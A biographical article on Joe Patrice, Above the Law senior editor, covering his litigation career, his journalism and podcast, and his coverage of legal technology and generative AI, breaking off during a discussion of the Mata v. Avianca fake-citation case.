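# Joe Patrice: from litigator to senior editor of Above the Law

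## Legal education, litigation practice and the move to writing

Joe Patrice is an American lawyer turned journalist and a senior editor at Above the Law (ATL), a US legal news and commentary site founded in 2006 and published by Breaking Media. He litigated in New York from 2001 to 2012, joined ATL's staff in 2013 and co-hosts its podcast, Thinking Like a Lawyer. The site closely covers Biglaw, the profession's nickname for the largest and best-paying US law firms. Patrice's own beat includes legal technology, which is software and services for legal work such as research, document review and billing. He now also covers generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or other content in response to a prompt. These systems sometimes produce hallucinated citations, which are made-up references to court decisions or made-up quotations from them. A lawyer who files one risks a sanction,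 a court-imposed penalty for misconduct that is often a fine. Patrice covers these errors for an audience of lawyers, and he has worked in litigation, where such filings are made. Legal Talk Network's *Joe Patrice* lists a March 2026 episode on AI hallucinations and a September episode on legal catastrophes that didn't involve generative AI.

Most of what is publicly known about Patrice's life before journalism comes from Patrice, and a good deal of it is jokes, though these are usually easy to spot. In an undated interview with State of Digital Publishing, he jokingly called himself a "Perennial Article III short-lister", meaning a regular candidate for a lifetime federal judgeship. When he introduced himself to readers of Above the Law as its new assistant editor, he said he was only "pretty sure" he had a law degree, having spent most of law school at a bar down the street. His staff biography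 at Above the Law lists the degree, both law firms and the dates without jokes, and these details match what he has told interviewers over the years. That is somewhat reassuring, though the site presumably got them from him too.

### Oregon, the LSAT and New York University

Patrice grew up just outside Portland and studied economics and political science at the University of Oregon. By his own account, he was a directionless student about to start his final term when he took the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the standardised exam for applicants to US law schools, which requires no knowledge of law. He got a good score, which he does not specify, and concluded that he should go to law school. He jokingly compared the decision to the film *Grosse Pointe Blank*, in which John Cusack's character becomes a hitman because of how he did on a service exam, but he seems to mean his account of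 the decision seriously.

He gave law students a consistent account on Legal Talk Network's *Finding Alternative Careers Law* (2016), a podcast episode about lawyers who had left traditional practice. Nobody in his family was a lawyer, so he had no one to ask about the work, and he felt that classmates with lawyers among their relatives or family friends had a head start. He enjoyed litigation but thought he had fallen into it largely because he had seen *Perry Mason*, the television series about a defence lawyer, and assumed that was what lawyers did. He later talked to transactional lawyers, who negotiate and draft deals, and decided that he would have been much better at their job. He advised the students to experiment early if they did not know what kind of practice they wanted.

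Patrice received his J.D., the standard US law degree, from New York University in 2001. A J.D. normally takes three years of full-time study, so he probably started in 1998. He remembers the school as collaborative, with students sharing notes and nobody hiding library books to sabotage classmates. He also remembers going out a lot.

American law professors often "cold call" students, questioning them in front of the class without warning. In the 2016 episode, Patrice recalls a cold call from Linda Silberman, whom he describes as the hardest professor he had. She was teaching from a draft of her own textbook and had asked students to mark any typos. The class had reached *International Shoe*, the 1945 Supreme Court decision on when a state's courts may hear a case against an out-of-state company. Patrice was correcting an error in the draft when she called his name, and he missed the question.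 When he explained what he had been doing, she told him that he was not helping himself and repeated the question, which he answered correctly.

### A global firm, then a boutique

Patrice's first employer was Cleary, Gottlieb, Steen & Hamilton, in New York. According to its *Annual Review 2008*, the firm had about 1,100 lawyers in 12 offices, including New York, London, Paris, Moscow, Hong Kong and Beijing, with practices that ranged from capital markets and bankruptcy to litigation and white-collar defence. If a company issues bonds to investors in several countries, a global firm like this can supply securities lawyers, tax lawyers and, if the investors later sue, litigators. New graduates join as associates, salaried lawyers who work under the partners. On a large case, a junior associate mostly researches the law, reads documents and drafts parts of briefs, the written arguments that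 go to the judge.

Cleary had an unusual practice representing governments. The company profile *Cleary, Gottlieb, Steen & Hamilton*, which describes the firm around 2000, counts several sovereign nations among its clients. According to ATL's biography, Patrice also represented "foreign sovereigns", along with individuals and institutions, in criminal and civil matters.

Before an American court can hear a lawsuit against a foreign state, it must decide whether the state is immune, a defense that ordinary defendants don't have. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, the state is immune unless an exception applies. One exception covers commercial activity, which the Supreme Court held in 1992 includes issuing bonds. A creditor who wins must still find property of the state that a court will let him seize.

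The best-known example of Cleary's work for sovereigns during Patrice's years in practice is its defense of Argentina. Business Recorder reported in late 2012 that the firm had spent a decade helping the country fend off bond investors who had refused its steeply discounted debt restructurings. A district judge had just ordered Argentina to put $1.33 billion into escrow for some of them, and an appeals court had put that order on hold. The case shows what representing a sovereign at Cleary could involve, but Patrice does not mention Argentina in any of these accounts, and there is no evidence that he worked on the case.

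After what he called "a few years", Patrice moved to Lankler Siffert & Wohl, which he describes as a white-collar criminal defence boutique. A boutique is a small firm that does one kind of work. White-collar crime includes fraud, bribery, insider trading and tax evasion. Much of the defence lawyer's job comes before anyone files a charge, and involves answering subpoenas, preparing clients for interviews with investigators and trying to talk prosecutors out of a case. Boutiques get a steady flow of clients from big firms. When the government investigates a company, a large firm usually represents the company, but the executives may need their own lawyers because the company's best defence may be to blame one of them.

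Patrice stayed for "several years". None of these accounts dates his move between the firms, so the best available chronology is that he worked at Cleary from 2001, spent the later part of his career at Lankler, and left in 2012.

In his introductory post, Patrice listed white-collar defence, trademark disputes and private securities cases, and said he had even represented the United Nations. Trademark disputes are about who may use a name or logo. In private securities cases, investors sue on their own behalf under the securities laws, whereas the government brings enforcement cases. The United Nations has even stronger protection from lawsuits than a state, because under a 1946 convention, which the United States has joined, nobody can sue it in a member country's courts unless it waives its immunity. Patrice does not say what the UN matter was or which firm handled it. The governments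 and the UN look more like Cleary clients than boutique clients, but that is a guess.

The Org's *Joe Patrice*, a directory entry, adds regulatory cases to the list, but neither it nor Patrice identifies any of them. Court filings list counsel and could help confirm his account, but he gives no case names to look up. Associates can also work on a case for years without signing anything that reaches the court. His description of his caseload is plausible for someone at these two firms, but for now it rests on his word.

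### What a Wells notice is

Patrice summed up his old life as living "from Wells notice to Wells notice", a play on living from pay cheque to pay cheque. Readers outside securities law would need the term "Wells notice" explained.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that regulates US securities markets. Its staff investigate suspected violations, but the commissioners decide whether to bring a case. When the staff tentatively decide to recommend one, they normally send the person or company a Wells notice, which sets out the suspected violations and invites a reply. The notice is named after John Wells, who chaired a committee that reviewed the SEC's enforcement practices in 1972. It warns of possible charges, but some recipients are never charged.

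A Wells notice begins a short and risky period of work for the defence lawyer. The reply, called a Wells submission, is the last good chance to persuade the agency that the facts are weak, that the law does not cover them or that the case is not worth bringing. It can also help to get a settlement. But it reveals the defence's arguments early, and the government can use what the client concedes in it, so lawyers sometimes advise sending nothing. The decision comes at the end of an investigation that may have lasted years, and the client's career may depend on it. Patrice's phrase suggests that SEC investigations made up a fair part of his practice, which fits both his time at the boutique and his mention of white-collar work.

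### Why he left in 2012

By his own account, Patrice left litigation when he could afford to. He looked at his savings and student loans and realised that he did not have to do the job any more. He told State of Digital Publishing that he had paid off the loans, but in the 2016 episode he said that a minuscule amount remained. Either way, he no longer needed a litigator's income to cover the debt.

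When Patrice thought about what to do next, he realized that the parts of the job he enjoyed were research and writing. The obvious choice for a lawyer with those interests is appellate practice. An appeal normally involves no new witnesses or evidence, and the lawyers argue, mostly on paper, about whether the lower court made a legal mistake. Patrice considered jobs closer to that work, then decided that he also wanted something creative that would let him be as caustic as possible. He probably meant the part about being caustic, given what he went on to write, although it sounds like another joke.

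There may be more to Patrice's departure from the law. In a later post, he credited "fortuitous circumstances" with getting him out, and Next Lawyer Up, the interview podcast he was pointing readers to, refers to "a set of perfect circumstances". Neither description specifies the circumstances, which could simply be the loans.

He does not seem to have left in anger. On Legal Talk Network's *Perfect Albums Vol 1 Modern Legal Journalism and Simpsons Trivia* (2022), he said he had liked his law firms, though he knew the profession still had screamers and bad managers. When State of Digital Publishing asked which problem he was tackling, he chose law school tuition. He argued that people who want to do public interest law see that repaying their loans almost requires a Biglaw salary, so they either take a Biglaw job or never apply to law school, and those who most need legal help go without.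 His own career fits the first half of that argument fairly well, since he started at a Biglaw firm and left practice once his loans no longer mattered. He has not said he would have chosen public interest work without them.

### Basketball, political rhetoric and West Point

Patrice left practice without a staff job in journalism and began as a freelancer. He wrote some pieces on college basketball, but mostly he wrote about political rhetoric. The Org lists an editorial role at an outlet called Recess Appointment, and since his Twitter handle at the time was @recessappt, some of the political writing probably appeared there. (A recess appointment is one that a president makes while the Senate is away and cannot vote on the nominee.)

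According to The Org, Patrice has coached debate at the United States Military Academy at West Point since 2005. If that date is right, he started about four years into his legal career and continued coaching while working as a litigator. In competitive college debate, students research a topic in advance and prepare to argue either side, which is similar to what a litigator does. The Org credits him with leading the team to consistent national recognition, though it does not list any results.

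Patrice also says that the Army has given him a couple of medals for the coaching. This is probably true, even though the claim appears in the original post next to an apparently joking warning to hostile commenters that he knows people who can kill with their bare hands. He calls the medals "honest to goodness", and the Army does give civilians awards for public service.

The freelance work also included a weekly column for ATL with no fixed subject. While writing it, he found he loved covering his old profession, and when the site needed someone full-time in 2013, he took the job.

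## Above the Law: contributor, senior editor and podcast host

Patrice joined the staff as an assistant editor, announcing the job in a post on Above the Law in February 2013. Readers already knew him as the "Thursday morning guy" because of his weekly column. As a columnist he had thought of himself as a "Minister Without Portfolio". He was now on the masthead and had a slightly clearer brief, to cover everything but pay particular attention to legal technology. He also said he enjoyed the commenters. His favourite had responded to his first column by asking if he was the dumber brother of Joe Francis, who made the *Girls Gone Wild* videos. Patrice considered this barely an insult because Francis had made millions.

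### When he became a senior editor

The Org dates his senior title to February 2013, but that can't be right because he announced the junior one that month. The directory probably paired his current title with his starting date.

The earliest dated byline that calls Patrice a senior editor is from 12 February 2020, on Above the Law's *Westlaw Uses AI To Prove Legislatures Are Entirely Predictable*, a post about a tool that estimates a bill's chance of passing. The site doesn't seem to have updated the byline later. Its data for the post records no edits after publication, and the byline links to a different web address for his second job than his 2024 byline does.

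Patrice seems not to have been a senior editor yet in October 2017, when David Lat, the site's founder, wrote on Above the Law about his "co-editors", Staci Zaretsky, Patrice and Kathryn Rubino. An undated listing in the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, also calls Zaretsky and Patrice editors rather than senior editors. It must describe the site after October 2017, because it gives Lat and his colleague Elie Mystal the titles they took that month. On this evidence, Patrice became a senior editor between October 2017 and February 2020.

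The later date is firmer than the earlier one. Lat may have meant "co-editors" loosely, and outsiders often drop the "senior". Legal Talk Network, which produces Patrice's podcast, still listed him as "an Editor" on its host page in November 2026. Its old episode pages don't help with dates either, because the network updates the biographies on them. For example, the page for its *Private Practice Tools Tech Roundup* (2016) includes a colleague whom Above the Law hired in 2021.

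Patrice was routinely using the title of senior editor by August 2021. But when an interviewer congratulated him on it in 2022, he said he didn't know that it was any different from being a regular editor.

### Three senior editors and no chief

Lat ran the site day to day from its launch in August 2006 until October 2017, when he stepped down as managing editor. He had just become a father, wanted a break from the daily news cycle, and thought it better to hand over while the site was doing well, after a year of record traffic and revenue. Mystal took charge as executive editor, and Lat stayed on until 2019 as editor at large, writing longer pieces. He then became a legal recruiter, as the ABA Journal's *Career of Above the Law founder and Legal Rebel takes another turn* reported.

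In January 2020 The Nation (2020), a progressive political magazine, hired Mystal as its justice correspondent and described him as the "outgoing executive editor" of Above the Law. The first known byline with Patrice's senior title came four weeks later, but nobody involved has said that Mystal's departure led to a promotion.

Zaretsky, Patrice and Rubino were now the site's three senior editors. In a 2022 interview on Legal Talk Network's Legal Toolkit podcast, Patrice recalled some talk of appointing an editor-in-chief. He had asked why, since the three already operated as "kind of a triumvirate". Above the Law's staff page lists them together, with no editor above them.

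Patrice, Zaretsky and Rubino had all worked at law firms and written for the site before it employed them as editors. Zaretsky started writing for it in August 2010 and became an editor in June 2011. Rubino had been a litigator at two large firms and then worked for a company that handles electronic evidence. She began a column under a pseudonym in 2013 and joined the staff in 2015. Patrice took the usual route from freelance column to full-time job.

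Chris Williams became assistant editor and social media manager in June 2021, according to Legal Talk Network's *Chris Williams*. Before that, he had written columns for an online magazine under a pen name and become slightly known in a Facebook group for law school memes. Patrice said it was useful to have someone just out of law school because the other editors were so far removed from it.

### A day's work

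In an undated interview with State of Digital Publishing, Patrice said he wrote two to five stories a day, each of 500 to 1,500 words. He also edited two or three freelance columnists every day. He mentioned the podcast, so the interview took place in 2015 or later, and his routine may have changed since.

On Tuesdays and Thursdays Patrice got up at about 6:30, prepared the morning round-up of links and travelled to the office in Greenwich Village for meetings. Most other days he worked from home. He could finish as early as three or as late as eight, and then kept watching for breaking news.

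Patrice said most of his work at Above the Law was "taking industry news and offering commentary". *S&C Hire Pair Of High Profile Skadden Dealmakers* (2024) is a typical example. Reuters had reported that two partners were leaving Skadden for Sullivan & Cromwell, another large firm, and had identified them in its headline as the lawyers who guided Elon Musk's $44 billion purchase of Twitter. Patrice linked to the Reuters story and wrote about the headline.

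Patrice joked that the two men had worked on other huge deals, but the press would remember them for one that went badly for their client. Musk had waived due diligence, the buyer's chance to inspect a company before committing. He had also agreed that Twitter could demand specific performance, meaning a court could order him to complete the purchase instead of just paying damages. When he tried to back out, he had few arguments for doing so. Patrice did not blame the lawyers, because Musk had told them to make the deal friendly to the seller. The joke depends on knowing what those two contract terms do, so a general reader might find the post merely rude.

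Other stories come from readers. Patrice said he got hundreds of emails a day and knew by name the people who regularly sent good tips. Several years before the 2022 interview, the site held a contest for the worst work travel story. One entry came from a law firm partner who, as an associate, had been stranded by snow at an airport with David Boies, one of the best-known trial lawyers in the country. Boies insisted on driving back to New York. They hit the side of the highway several times, then left the youngest associate to return the battered rental car. When Patrice met Boies years later, he asked if the story was true, and Boies said it pretty much was.

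### Perspective instead of balance

The Legal Toolkit's host, Jared Correia, asked Patrice how he kept his political coverage fair and balanced. "I have no interest in fair and balanced," Patrice answered. He named as a major influence Hunter S. Thompson, who put himself and his opinions at the centre of his reporting. Patrice took from him the idea that a journalist's job is to have a perspective and tell the story from it. He admitted that his answer was the most hackneyed one available and that real journalists would rightly be shamed for giving it, but he felt that as a former lawyer he could get away with it.

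Patrice then gave an example from that day's work. Justice Stephen Breyer had just announced his retirement from the Supreme Court, and Williams had drafted a straightforward news story that touched on it. Patrice told him that nobody cared what Above the Law thought about the nomination process, because anyone who wanted that story would read it in *The Washington Post* or *Slate*. The site's angle was Georgetown's law school, so the story had to lead with Georgetown and treat the Supreme Court as background. Patrice did not explain the Georgetown connection, but it was almost certainly the row over Ilya Shapiro, whom the school had just hired and who had tweeted that President Biden's pledge to nominate a Black woman ruled out the best candidate.

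This is good editing advice, but Patrice's point was about competition and had little to do with objectivity. A strictly neutral trade reporter could make the same change for the same reason. When one legal technology company buys another, he said, the site can tell the story however it likes because "we're the only place people are reading that", but it needs its own angle when the whole press is covering an event.

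Patrice also argues against journalistic objectivity, which he called a noble pursuit that is "very easily hacked". If 99% of scientists say one thing about climate change and 1% say another, a journalist who believes that every story needs two sides will invite one person from each camp, and the audience will see an even contest. Anyone with a fringe position can exploit this by complaining that the journalist has left out the other side. Patrice would rather have reporters be open about their biases and let the audience take them into account.

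The argument works well against giving both sides equal time, but many defenders of objectivity don't believe in equal time either. They want reporters to check facts, ask the people they criticise for a response, and give each claim the weight that the evidence supports. A reporter who did this would describe a 99-to-1 split accurately, even if the 1% complained.

The main objection to openly opinionated reporting is that declaring a bias doesn't remove it. Readers who know that a writer dislikes a law firm can discount the insults, but not what the writer left out, because they don't know what it was. They would need to read about the firm elsewhere, and by Patrice's own account there is sometimes no other coverage. His approach therefore seems safest on stories like Breyer's retirement or the Skadden partners' move, where Reuters had already published the plain version, and riskiest on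 niche stories that only Above the Law covers.

Patrice would probably reply that the profession needs criticism. In the same interview he defended stories about abusive partners against young lawyers who had called them sensationalist. He said the point was to help the profession improve, and that a lawyer who was happy at one firm shouldn't assume everyone else was.

The people he writes about may see it differently. JDJournal's opinion piece *What is Wrong With Above the Law and Joe Patrice?* complained about "another negative article" on Harrison Barnes, a recruiter who had published résumé guidelines for lawyers. The piece is weak evidence that Patrice was unfair, because it is openly partisan and questions whether he counts as a writer.

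### The second job

Patrice also works, or until recently worked, as a legal recruiter. The Org lists him as a managing director of RPN Executive Search from January 2019. Legal recruiters find lawyers for law firms and companies, and the employer usually pays their fee. RPN seems to do a good deal of work with in-house lawyers, who are employed by the companies they advise. Law360, a legal news service, mentions the firm in stories from 2019 to 2021 about general counsel pay and in-house hiring.

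This gives him a possible conflict of interest, because Above the Law often covers hiring, pay and moves between firms. Patrice discloses the job in his bylines, including those of February 2020, August 2021 and May 2024. The May 2024 disclosure is at the foot of the post about the two Skadden partners, whose move is the kind that recruiters arrange, though there is no sign that RPN was involved. Disclosing the job fits his view that journalists should be open about where they stand, but his biographies on the site's staff page and his podcast page leave it out.

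It is unclear how much recruiting he does or whether he still does it. Given his writing schedule, it is unlikely to have been full-time.

### Thinking Like a Lawyer

Patrice and Mystal launched the podcast on 12 March 2015. In a press release for the podcast's tenth anniversary (Legal Talk Network, 2025), Patrice said that something funny happened in the first couple of minutes of their first recording, and that from then on they knew their "vibe".

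The podcast was originally meant to look at everyday subjects as a lawyer would, but the early shows were looser. In the November 2016 episode, the hosts talked to Lat about a conference on the future of legal practice and then argued with each other about public schools. Legal Talk Network also lists episodes in which they advised prospective students on choosing a law school.

Rubino was filling in for Mystal well before he left in 2020. On Legal Talk Network's *So Many Mistakes So Little Time* (2019), she and Patrice improvised for half an hour because Mystal overslept and missed the recording. The episode description compared Above the Law to "a late-stage rock band". That December, the introduction to Legal Talk Network's *The Top Stories of 2019* (2019) still named Mystal and Patrice as the hosts, although Patrice went through the site's ten biggest stories of the year without him.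 Mystal returned as a guest for the 200th episode, Legal Talk Network's *Elie Mystal's Back The Prodigal Podcast Host Returns* (2021), which covered law school debt and how it differs by race.

Williams later joined Patrice and Rubino, and the show settled into a weekly discussion of the most popular stories on the site. The first 200 episodes took almost six years, or about two every three weeks, while the next 200 took four years, or close to one a week. Mystal returned again for the 400th episode in February 2025.

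By the anniversary, the podcast had passed 3.5 million downloads, according to the release. That averages nearly 9,000 an episode, which is respectable for a show about the legal profession, although not everyone who downloads an episode listens to it. On Apple Podcasts' *Above the Law* page, the show has a rating of 3.9 out of 5 from 508 listeners.

Williams left on 1 July 2026, though Apple's description still listed him as a host that October. In a fairly typical episode that month, the hosts discussed a White House press secretary who had called herself a lawyer after failing the California bar exam, then pay rises at one large firm and a new parental leave policy at another. In November they covered the collapse of the law firm Weil, subpoenas to law firms after the midterm elections and, on 25 November, why so many firms were rejecting transparency. They also discuss AI fairly often,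 usually because a lawyer has misused it.

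## How legal technology became a regular part of the job

Patrice was covering legal technology almost ten years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When he announced his new job on Above the Law in 2013, he promised "a particular eye on legal tech". He compared himself to Krieger, the spy agency's mad scientist in the animated series *Archer*. He didn't mention any technical training, and nothing else in his career suggests he had any.

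### The editor before him

Patrice may have got the subject because Chris Danzig, who covered it for the site, had just left. In *Mother, Tell Your Children Not To Read My Stories*, Danzig introduced himself as a new full-time editor who had spent the past year covering technology and West Coast legal news for the site, and he asked readers for tips on both. He had gone to journalism school and covered legal technology for InsideCounsel, a magazine for in-house lawyers, and he said he never wanted to practise law. In November 2012, he said goodbye in *Departure memo its time to move on* (Danzig, 2012) and left for a start-up.

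Patrice arrived about three months later, also as an assistant editor, and covered one of Danzig's two subjects. He probably inherited the technology beat, but this is an inference, because Danzig named no successor and Patrice did not mention Danzig.

Patrice had some practical experience with office technology, which he discussed on his podcast in Legal Talk Network's *Private Practice Tools and Tech Roundup* (2016). At a large firm, he said, a lawyer could send a job to word processing overnight and have a hundred people typing it. At his boutique he had to do everything himself, so he had to think about which tools would help.

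Other writers at Above the Law also covered legal technology. According to Stanford Law School's *Fresh Intelligentcia*, an undated news round-up, the site hired Robert Ambrogi, a veteran legal technology journalist, to write a column called "This Week in Legal Tech". In the 2016 episode, David Lat called another contributor, Jeff Bennion, "one of our technology columnists".

### Logos, laptops and the cloud

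Most of the legal technology beat was fairly mundane. Above the Law's *New Look MyCase Unveils New Feature To Streamline Workflow* (2022), published six months before ChatGPT's release, is a good example. MyCase sells practice management software, which law firms use to keep track of their cases, documents and bills. Its new feature, MyCase Drive, synced files between a firm's computers and a central online store. Patrice explained the feature, gave the price ($79 per user per month, after a ten-day trial), quoted the chief executive and a satisfied customer, and called it a "win-win proposition for lawyers". He spent the last third of the post on the company's new logo and mourned the old one, a cartoon figure he called "High-Fiving Lawyer Buddy".

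Conferences were another large part of the job. Legal Talk Network lists Patrice on a panel about emerging technology at Above the Law's own Converge conference in March 2015. In October 2016 he discussed legal technology start-ups before another of the site's events, the Academy for Private Practice, and in October 2019 he joined a panel of legal journalists at the annual conference of Clio, a competitor of MyCase. He also talked on a podcast in February 2018 about what it was like to switch from Windows to a Mac and whether tablets were useful to a business.

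Lawyers' worries about the cloud (other companies' computers, reached over the internet) came up in the November 2016 episode of Patrice's own podcast. He, Mystal and Lat had just come back from the Academy for Private Practice in Philadelphia, where a panel had debated whether lawyers could trust the cloud with their clients' secrets. Lat thought they could. Paper files weren't safe either, he said, repeating the panel's stories of a burgled law office and a flooded one. He thought it might one day be malpractice *not* to use the cloud. People at the conference had told Patrice much the same, provided the firm managed its cloud storage properly.

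When the pandemic shut down the conferences, Patrice covered an online replacement. In Above the Law's *What If You Threw A Conference And No One Came* (2020), he wrote that Larry Port of Rocket Matter, another practice management company, had called him with the idea early in the lockdown. Less than a month later, about 300 lawyers had registered for two days of sessions on working from home, and the $25 fee went to coronavirus charities. Patrice spoke on a panel with other legal technology journalists, who he said normally used the trade shows to compare notes.

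Mergers were the other staple, news he thought only Above the Law's readers saw. In his 2022 interview on Legal Talk Network, he said of the site's product reviews and technology coverage, "Obviously, I do that part of our reporting." This is the clearest evidence that the "particular eye" of 2013 had become a regular responsibility. When the host said that the product reviews and white papers he wrote weren't real journalism, Patrice disagreed, at least for legal technology. That is a generous definition of journalism, since companies often publish white papers to promote their own products.

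### The robot lawyer of 2016

Patrice also wrote about AI in these years, but it was one kind of product among many. In May 2016, Addady (2016) reported in *Meet Ross, the World's First Robot Lawyer* that BakerHostetler, one of the largest US firms, would use a program called ROSS in its bankruptcy practice of nearly 50 lawyers. ROSS used technology from IBM's Watson, the system that had beaten champion Ken Jennings on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Lawyers would ask it research questions in ordinary English, and it would search the law and suggest answers.

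In an undated Above the Law article about the news, Patrice saw no point in resisting. He expected ROSS to help lawyers serve their clients, and thought it could not, "for now, at least", replace the experienced lawyer who interpreted what it found. He worried about inexperienced lawyers. A junior associate might bill 15 hours for a memo on how courts in several states had handled one question. If ROSS could gather the cases in seconds, neither the partner nor the client would have reason to pay for those hours, but Patrice thought associates became good lawyers through that "mental drudgery". He doubted that law schools would make up for the lost training.

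He thought this threatened the structure of large firms. Under the "Cravath System", named after a New York firm, a firm hires many promising graduates, trains them on the unpleasant work and eventually makes the best partners. If the unpleasant work disappeared, Patrice argued, the firm would no longer need most of those graduates and would have to "rebuild itself from scratch". He called this the legal industry apocalypse, and he didn't think law firms were good at changing quickly.

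FindLaw, a legal information site, quoted the article and agreed that AI might interfere with training. But it doubted that AI would replace most lawyers, because technology had transformed the law many times before and lawyers had survived. This doesn't really answer Patrice, who had asked where the next generation of experienced lawyers would come from. His argument was weaker on ROSS itself. He took its speed more or less for granted and credited the program to IBM, although a start-up, ROSS Intelligence, had built it. The start-up closed in 2021, after Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, sued it for copying Westlaw's material, but the training problem remained.

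### Calmer by 2020

Patrice sounded much less worried in his February 2020 Above the Law post about Westlaw's bill-predicting tool. He wrote that people who lament that robots will replace us are "usually wrong" because a human will still be involved somewhere, though he allowed that automation could hurt individuals in the short term. The tool used machine learning to find patterns in past data, and it weighed more than 250 factors. The company gave the example that an environmental bill's chances of passing might change if it said "climate change" instead of "global warming".

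Patrice thought this refuted textualism, the theory that judges should interpret a law by its words rather than by what the lawmakers intended, because there was now "hard data" that the choice of words was just public relations cover for donors. But the company had provided no such data. It had only described what its tool *could* show, without saying which phrase did better, and a correlation would not have revealed the lawmakers' motives anyway. Patrice also gave no figure for how often the predictions were right, which a lawyer thinking of buying the tool would want to know.

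A year later, in Above the Law's *New Book Aims To Demystify A.I. For Lawyers* (2021), he described how lawyers' attitudes to AI had changed. First came endless promises that were never plausible, then a backlash, and then lawyers discovered that their research software had been using AI all along. He thought they were now too unimaginative about it. The book was by Noah Waisberg and Alexander Hudek of Kira Systems, which made contract-review software, and Patrice recommended it to both nervous and enthusiastic lawyers. He wrote that the robots were coming, though they wouldn't take over the profession, and that how comfortable lawyers were with them would define the practice of law.

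Patrice's opinion of AI had become more favourable by the time ChatGPT appeared. But he had based it on tools that found, sorted or predicted things, while ChatGPT could write legal briefs.

### AI gets its own section

Above the Law announced a new section, AI Legal Beat, on 6 July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. *Introducing ‘AI Legal Beat’* (2023) promised research, commentary, podcasts and a newsletter, and said that generative AI was now "front and center" in almost any conversation about innovation. It did not name Patrice or any other writer. The *AI Legal Beat* page has since carried a guide to the warning signs in generative AI, a story about a law school that required its students to get an AI certificate, and figures on record investment in legal technology.

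By August 2026, AI appeared twice in the site's main menu. "Artificial Intelligence Tools" was listed under "Legal Tech" with document management, billing and other categories, much as it would have been in 2019. "AI" was also a separate heading at the same level as "Legal Tech".

Patrice also kept writing the older kinds of story. In February, *Startup Alley Competition Proves It Continues To Be All About AI* (Patrice, 2024) reported on the start-up contest at the American Bar Association's technology show. Less than two weeks later, he wrote again about a MyCase product in *Lawyers Spend Way Too Much Time Dealing With Expenses* (Patrice, 2024). That June, *LexisNexis Purchases Contract Drafting Tool, Brazilian Butt Lift* (Patrice, 2024) covered the research company LexisNexis's purchase of a firm called Henchman. A list of his posts from about the same time includes at least seven stories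 on generative AI or OpenAI, as well as coverage of free accounting software for members of a state bar.

Patrice's author page in August 2026 gives a more recent example. These were the first eight items on it:

| Item, in order | Site's label | About AI tools? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greenberg Traurig, a large firm, and Thomson Reuters on how people should work with AI | Technology | Yes |
| NetDocuments on what lawyers pay for a right answer from AI | Technology | Yes |
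| An AI tool for litigation | Sponsored Content | Left out |
| A ruling against handcuffing children who fall asleep on field trips | Courts | No |
| A podcast episode on a double jeopardy argument | Podcasts | No |
| Agentic AI and "the QWERTY problem" | Technology | Yes |
| The indictment of a former federal prosecutor | Small Law Firms | No |
| Human oversight of AI in document review | Sponsored Content, Legal Technology | Left out |

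(Agentic AI plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a new human prompt for each one.)

Leaving out the two sponsored items, three of the six articles are about AI tools. Six articles are too few to show how much of his work is about AI, since they represent about two or three days' output at the pace he once described. They are also from August, when the International Legal Technology Association usually holds its annual conference and technology companies have more to announce. A proper estimate would need at least a year of his posts. Still, all three technology stories are about AI, which would have been surprising in 2019.

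### The companies he covers also advertise

Both sponsored items in that list are also about AI. Companies Patrice covers often pay to promote themselves on Above the Law, which publishes lists thanking its advertisers. *Thanks So Much To Our Advertisers* (March 2020) includes Thomson Reuters and Rocket Matter. Patrice had written about Thomson Reuters' Westlaw the month before and wrote about Rocket Matter's conference the month after. *A big thanks to our fantastic advertisers* (2022), published the month after his post on MyCase Drive, includes MyCase. In *Thanks a bunch to our advertisers* (2025), more than 20 of the 28 advertisers sold legal software or research services. Among them were Thomson Reuters and NetDocuments, the subjects of two of the three AI articles in the 2026 snapshot.

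The site has also had an interest in promoting legal technology. Above the Law's *Evolution At Evolve The Law* (2018) introduced a new director at the site and described the mission of Evolve Law, a group for legal technologists, as spreading the message "adopt or perish". At the 2016 conference, Mystal and another journalist taught an audience of mostly technology vendors how to pitch stories to the press.

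None of this shows that advertisers influenced what Patrice wrote. His posts about them were friendly, but product news usually is, and he was at least as warm about the book from Kira Systems, which is on neither the 2020 nor the 2022 list. One comparison is weak evidence either way. A systematic difference between his coverage of advertisers and of similar companies that didn't advertise would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have looked for one.

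The site labels sponsored items and names its advertisers, and Patrice marked his link to the Kira book as an affiliate link, which normally pays the site a commission on sales. But he did not mention in his posts on Westlaw, Rocket Aid and MyCase that the companies were advertisers around that time, and no known written policy required him to. To learn this, a reader would have to find the advertiser lists and compare their dates with those of the posts.

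## What Patrice argues about lawyers and generative AI

Patrice's main argument is that lawyers, not the software, are to blame when they cite fake cases generated by AI. He first argued this in May 2023 about *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawsuit that made hallucinated citations famous, and he still holds lawyers responsible. But he now also thinks AI makes lawyers check their work less carefully, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2023.

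### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers replied that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that deadline, and they cited decisions that said so, six of which ChatGPT had made up.

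Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of 22 June 2023 explains how this happened. Steven Schwartz did the research, but he couldn't practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. Their firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of super search engine, and typed requests such as "show me more cases". Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the decisions. The judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The lawyers didn't admit what had happened until 25 May. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two men and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as an author.

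### Patrice's argument in 2023

Patrice responded in Above the Law before the ruling, when the press was mostly blaming ChatGPT. He argued that lawyers had always had to read search results before citing them, because a first search on a database such as Westlaw or Lexis rarely turned up the right case. Generative AI might reduce the number of searches, but it didn't remove that duty. Patrice blamed Schwartz for not reading the full opinions, and thought he would have been at fault even if the cases had been real. Patrice compared the filing to one that pasted in the first ten results of a database search.

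Schwartz's excuse was that he hadn't known ChatGPT's answers could be false. Patrice didn't think this mattered, because "you still have to read the frickin' opinions!" He also thought someone should have been suspicious of a whole page of quotation exactly on point for such an obscure question.

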